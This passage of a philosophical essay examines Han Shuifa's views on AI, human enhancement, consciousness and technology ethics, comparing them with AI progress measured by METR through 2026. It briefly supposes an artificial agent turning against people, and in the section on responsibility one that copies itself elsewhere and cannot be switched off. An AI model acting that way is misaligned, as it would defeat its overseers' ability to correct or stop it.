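This argument confuses working on AI with becoming more intelligent. In 2019, AI could improve only if people kept working on it, but those people did not have to become more intelligent themselves. None of the people who built AlphaGo could have beaten Ke Jie. Han sees the difficulty and asks whether humans' own mental and physical powers grow along with what their inventions let them do. He answers that they must, because evolution has not ended. But natural evolution takes many generations and need not favour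 intelligence. Deliberate enhancement could be faster, but it has hardly begun. A gene-edited embryo takes about twenty years to grow up, and brain implants have so far mostly restored abilities, such as by letting paralysed people control a computer.

Better tools make people more able in one sense. An engineer with a computer can design a bridge that no engineer could design by hand, but without the computer the engineer is no better at arithmetic than before, and may be worse. This hardly matters as long as the tool does what its user wants. If an artificial agent turned against people, though, they would lose the abilities they had only through it. Han's reply therefore works for weak AI but fails for artificial agents, which are what the pessimists fear.

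He also expects artificial agents to speed up human evolution by competing with people, as he thinks earlier tools did. But competition can improve only those who survive it and have time to adapt.

### The article and AI in 2026

AI has improved much faster than any method of human enhancement could improve people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues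 (2026) added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The figures also bear on what Han reported as the mainstream view in 2019, that artificial agents were not in prospect. Models now carry out long pieces of work on their own, so describing AI as a set of specialists in narrow fields is no longer accurate. But METR's staff choose the tasks, and the time horizon does not measure whether a model sets its own goals. Han's definition of an artificial agent requires both broad ability and self-chosen goals, and current models have shown broad ability far more clearly than self-chosen goals.

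Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, separates the two more sharply. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, published in the same journal as Han's article, Yang (2025) argues that the move from tool to agent is a break in AI's development rather than a continuation of earlier progress. METR's steady trend does not refute this, because it measures how much models can do, not whose purposes they serve.

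Han's claim that people still direct AI's development has some support. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth testing, or which argument is better, takes judgement that is hard to check by computer.

But AI now does part of the work of improving AI. METR studied this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration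 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Lifland and colleagues now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, in 2027 a company will probably be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. AI could then keep improving even if people stopped working on it, which Han's 2019 argument ruled out.

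## Statements on AI after the 2019 article

### Consciousness and freedom

Han's article on the four levels of freedom (自由的四个层面) went online on 1 September 2019, less than three months after the humanism article. Han does not mention AI in the newer article's abstract, but his subject is consciousness, which matters for comparing people with machines. He describes freedom as an ability of consciousness, or reason, in relation to nature. Kant kept knowledge of nature apart from freedom, but Han treats them as levels of a single activity. On this view, a physicist who devises a theory is already exercising a kind of freedom.

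Han holds that consciousness is irreducible and can construct things autonomously, decide freely and imagine. He says nobody can yet explain why it has these powers, because an unfathomable gap separates consciousness from the physical world. For example, neuroscientists can trace how light from a tomato sets off activity in the brain, but that does not explain why anyone experiences red.

This gap makes it hard to draw a firm line between people and machines. If nobody knows why brains produce consciousness, nobody can prove that a computer must lack it or that a sufficiently intelligent one must have it.

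In June Han had been more hopeful about studying the mind through AI. In the humanism article, he proposed testing theories of the mind by trial and error. Researchers would build an AI system based on their theory of a mental process. If it succeeded, they would have understood at least part of the brain's mechanism, and if it failed, either the theory or the system would be at fault. But Han also noted that AI mostly does not imitate the brain. A working system may therefore show only one way of doing a task, and the brain may use another.

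The September article gives another reason to doubt that exchanging memories would destroy free will: a person with borrowed memories could still construct, decide and imagine.

### The keynotes in Beijing and Bonn

Han had already connected Kant with AI in his keynote at the Beijing conference on 7 June 2019. The conference programme gives only the keynote's title. In 2025 he told Zovko that he had used the talk to discuss how Kant anticipated basic problems in AI, but he did not list them.

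One likely candidate is how separate inputs become the experience of a single world. Kant held that the senses supply only a stream of impressions, which the mind must combine according to rules before we can experience a lasting object. Robotics engineers face a similar problem, since a camera supplies only changing pixel values and the software has to treat a cup in one frame as the same cup in the next. But Kant was also asking what entitles people to apply concepts such as cause to everything they experience, and building a robot that tracks cups reliably does not answer that question.

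Han's next known texts and talks were not about AI. He mentioned the Beijing conference but not AI in his 2021 essay for Freunde Kants, and he lectured on the study of consciousness in 2022.

Kant-Gesellschaft (2024), the society that organised the Bonn congress with the city's university, listed his keynote for 10 September 2024. Its full title, "Cognition and Meta-method: Kant's Philosophical Method Revised", suggests a lecture on Kant's method and doesn't mention AI. The congress had a session on AI the day before, with two talks. Jana Baum asked whether the Apperception Engine, a program inspired by Kant's account of how the mind unifies experience, can have theoretical knowledge. Karoline Reinhardt asked when algorithmic discrimination is wrong. Han was scheduled to chair a session on Kant and non-Western philosophy at the same time.

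### People at the centre

Han spoke about AI at greater length in the conversation that Zovko published in September 2025. He defends anthropocentrism, the position that human beings and justice among them are the final purpose of action and technology, and concludes that it must exclude any "artificial intelligence-centrism". He does not define this term, but it would presumably cover the view that human extinction is acceptable as long as cleverer machines carry on.

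Rejecting that view leaves open whether a machine could matter morally. People can put human beings first and still think cruelty to animals is wrong, and they could take the same attitude to a conscious machine. In 2019 Han expected universal principles of reason to be compatible with several kinds of intelligence, but in 2025 he discusses no rational beings other than people.

He does argue briefly to Zovko that if the Earth is the only oasis of life in the universe, anthropocentrism is all the more certain. But if life is that rare, people have a reason to protect all of it, including the species they endanger.

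Han sees the fundamental difference between people and AI as the fact that every person is a unique individual. In his view, groups from religious communities to states get their own character from their individual members. He connects this with the Chinese ideal of harmony without uniformity (和而不同), in which people live together peacefully without becoming alike. He argues that people need to appreciate and respect one another because they differ. He does not expect everyone to admire everyone else, but he holds that within the law everyone owes others a minimum of respect.

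A company can run a thousand identical copies of an AI model, whereas nobody can copy a person. But an AI system could also be unique. Copies that keep separate memories of their work would gradually come to differ, and a developer could train a model and never copy it.

Uniqueness does not give anything dignity either, since every pebble is unique and we don't owe pebbles respect. Kant based dignity on reason, which people have in common, so two people with the same personality would each have dignity. They could also wrong each other, for instance by lying, so respect would still be necessary if differences disappeared. Han's point about individuality explains why a varied society is worth having, but he needs Kant's account of reason to explain why each person in it has dignity.

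### Limits on technology

Zovko also asked about gene technology. Han considers it riskier than pollution because it could contaminate the structure of human life. He says it must never endanger humanity's fundamental interests, which include the integrity of mind and body, the sense of beauty and the continuity of generations. He also says it must not undermine what people in each era think about health, the ideal body and their own place in history.

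This second limit is hard to reconcile with Han's 2019 thought experiment about early humans who reject clothes and houses. He presented them as mistaken, but they defended their refusal by citing their view of the body and their culture, which would be acceptable reasons under his 2025 standard.

The standard is also too permissive in some cases. If people in some era prize height or pale skin, parents who edit an embryo to be tall or pale conform to that era's ideal of the body. Han observes that extensive tattooing and gender transition have changed ideas about the body without changing genes, and he infers that some genetic changes would likewise affect people's form but not their essence. He does not explain how to identify those changes.

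Han does not want to stop research. He regards the desire for knowledge as part of human nature, so suppressing science would mean suppressing human reason. He points out that nuclear science produced atomic weapons but also brought benefits in energy, medicine, industry and agriculture. He thinks people can and should limit how they use technology and apply the strictest scrutiny to its use on human beings.

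Han goes too far when he says that scientific development cannot be halted. A country can forbid experiments in human cloning and still let its scientists study almost everything else, and the ban doesn't stop anyone from being curious. Research and use can also be the same act. When He Jiankui edited the twins' genes, he was both running an experiment and using the technology on two children.

Han's tests for using technology on people are dignity, which he calls the fundamental premise, and safety. A use can pass one test and fail the other. An experimental brain implant may be unsafe, but researchers who give it to a volunteer may still be respecting her dignity if she understands and accepts the dangers. A surgeon who secretly gave her a safe implant would violate her dignity. Han's wording suggests that dignity comes first, but he does not discuss what to do when the two conflict.

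### Three Kantian grounds for responsibility

Zovko's last question was about responsibility in science and technology, the theme of an October 2025 conference at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. He expected Han to take part, but the conversation appeared a month before the conference, so it is not evidence that Han spoke there. Han replied that the subject concerned human beings' responsibility to themselves, and he argued for that responsibility on three Kantian grounds.

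Han starts from the principle that humanity is an end. He holds that technology must serve human existence and development and must never subordinate people to technological means. He considers this especially urgent for AI and gene technology.

He then appeals to the Enlightenment motto "dare to use your own reason". Because science and technology come from that use of reason, he thinks responsible people will limit misuse but not inquiry itself.

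Finally, Han argues that because nobody has absolute knowledge of the world or knows humanity's ultimate fate, the present generation has a duty to make dignity and safety govern how people apply technology.

The argument from uncertainty needs another premise, because people cannot foresee all the results of holding back either. If doctors never develop a gene therapy, patients it would have saved will die. Han supplies that premise elsewhere in the conversation, when he warns that misused gene technology could do irreparable harm. Regulators can withdraw a faulty medicine but not a genetic change that children have already inherited. This reasoning applies less clearly to AI. A company can switch off a faulty chatbot but might not be able to stop an artificial agent that had copied itself elsewhere.

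This ground is also less Kantian than the others. Kant held that we cannot know what lies beyond possible experience, but the effects of editing a gene lie within it, and scientists may not have discovered them yet. Han himself remarks that people in Kant's time had not clearly recognised how uncertain humanity's future is.

### Did Han change his mind?

In 2019 Han looked forward to changes in the nature of human beings and saw the uncertainty of the future as a reason for optimism. By 2025 he treated the integrity of mind and body as a permanent interest and saw that uncertainty as a reason for caution.

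He also changed his account of what distinguishes people from machines. In 2019 he suggested that feelings and a sense of beauty might give people a special advantage. In 2025 he instead named unique individuality, which he had earlier expected people to lose if they could exchange whole sets of memories.

There is also a good case that his views stayed much the same. Han never recommended sharing memories, and he warned about its effect on personal identity. In the 2019 article he also discussed a European Parliament resolution against all human cloning, and conceded that the appeal to human dignity and rights was the most persuasive objection. He already wanted technology to serve people, and in 2025 he still opposed halting research and treated the direction of human evolution as an open question. He told Zovko that he had consistently upheld anthropocentrism.

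Some of the difference comes from what Han was responding to. He wrote the 2019 article against people who feared change, whereas Zovko asked him about irreversible dangers and preserving human dignity. He may have stressed different parts of the same view in each case.

In 2019 Han expected those who opposed altering human beings to explain why people as they are now should be the standard. In 2025 he shifted the burden of proof to those who want to make such changes, expecting them to show that dignity and safety would be preserved. This brings him closer to Jonas and Habermas, whom he had criticised for being too attached to the present. His views on research itself have hardly changed.

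### From principles to rules

Han tells Zovko that society needs timely and appropriate norms and preventive mechanisms, but he does not propose any. On editing reproductive cells, the most disputed case, he restates his anthropocentrism but does not say whether the law should permit such editing. He also does not say what body would judge whether a technology is safe enough, which AI systems developers may build, or which decisions people must keep for themselves. He is more specific about the environment, saying which countries should contribute more and what they should help to build.

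Han's principles could support at least one concrete rule, a ban on the back doors in brain-computer interfaces that he warned about in 2019. The wearer could not agree to hidden control, just as Kant's lender could not agree to a false promise, so whoever installed the back door would be using the wearer merely as a means. A government that accepted humanity as an end would therefore have a reason for the ban, even if the devices were otherwise safe.
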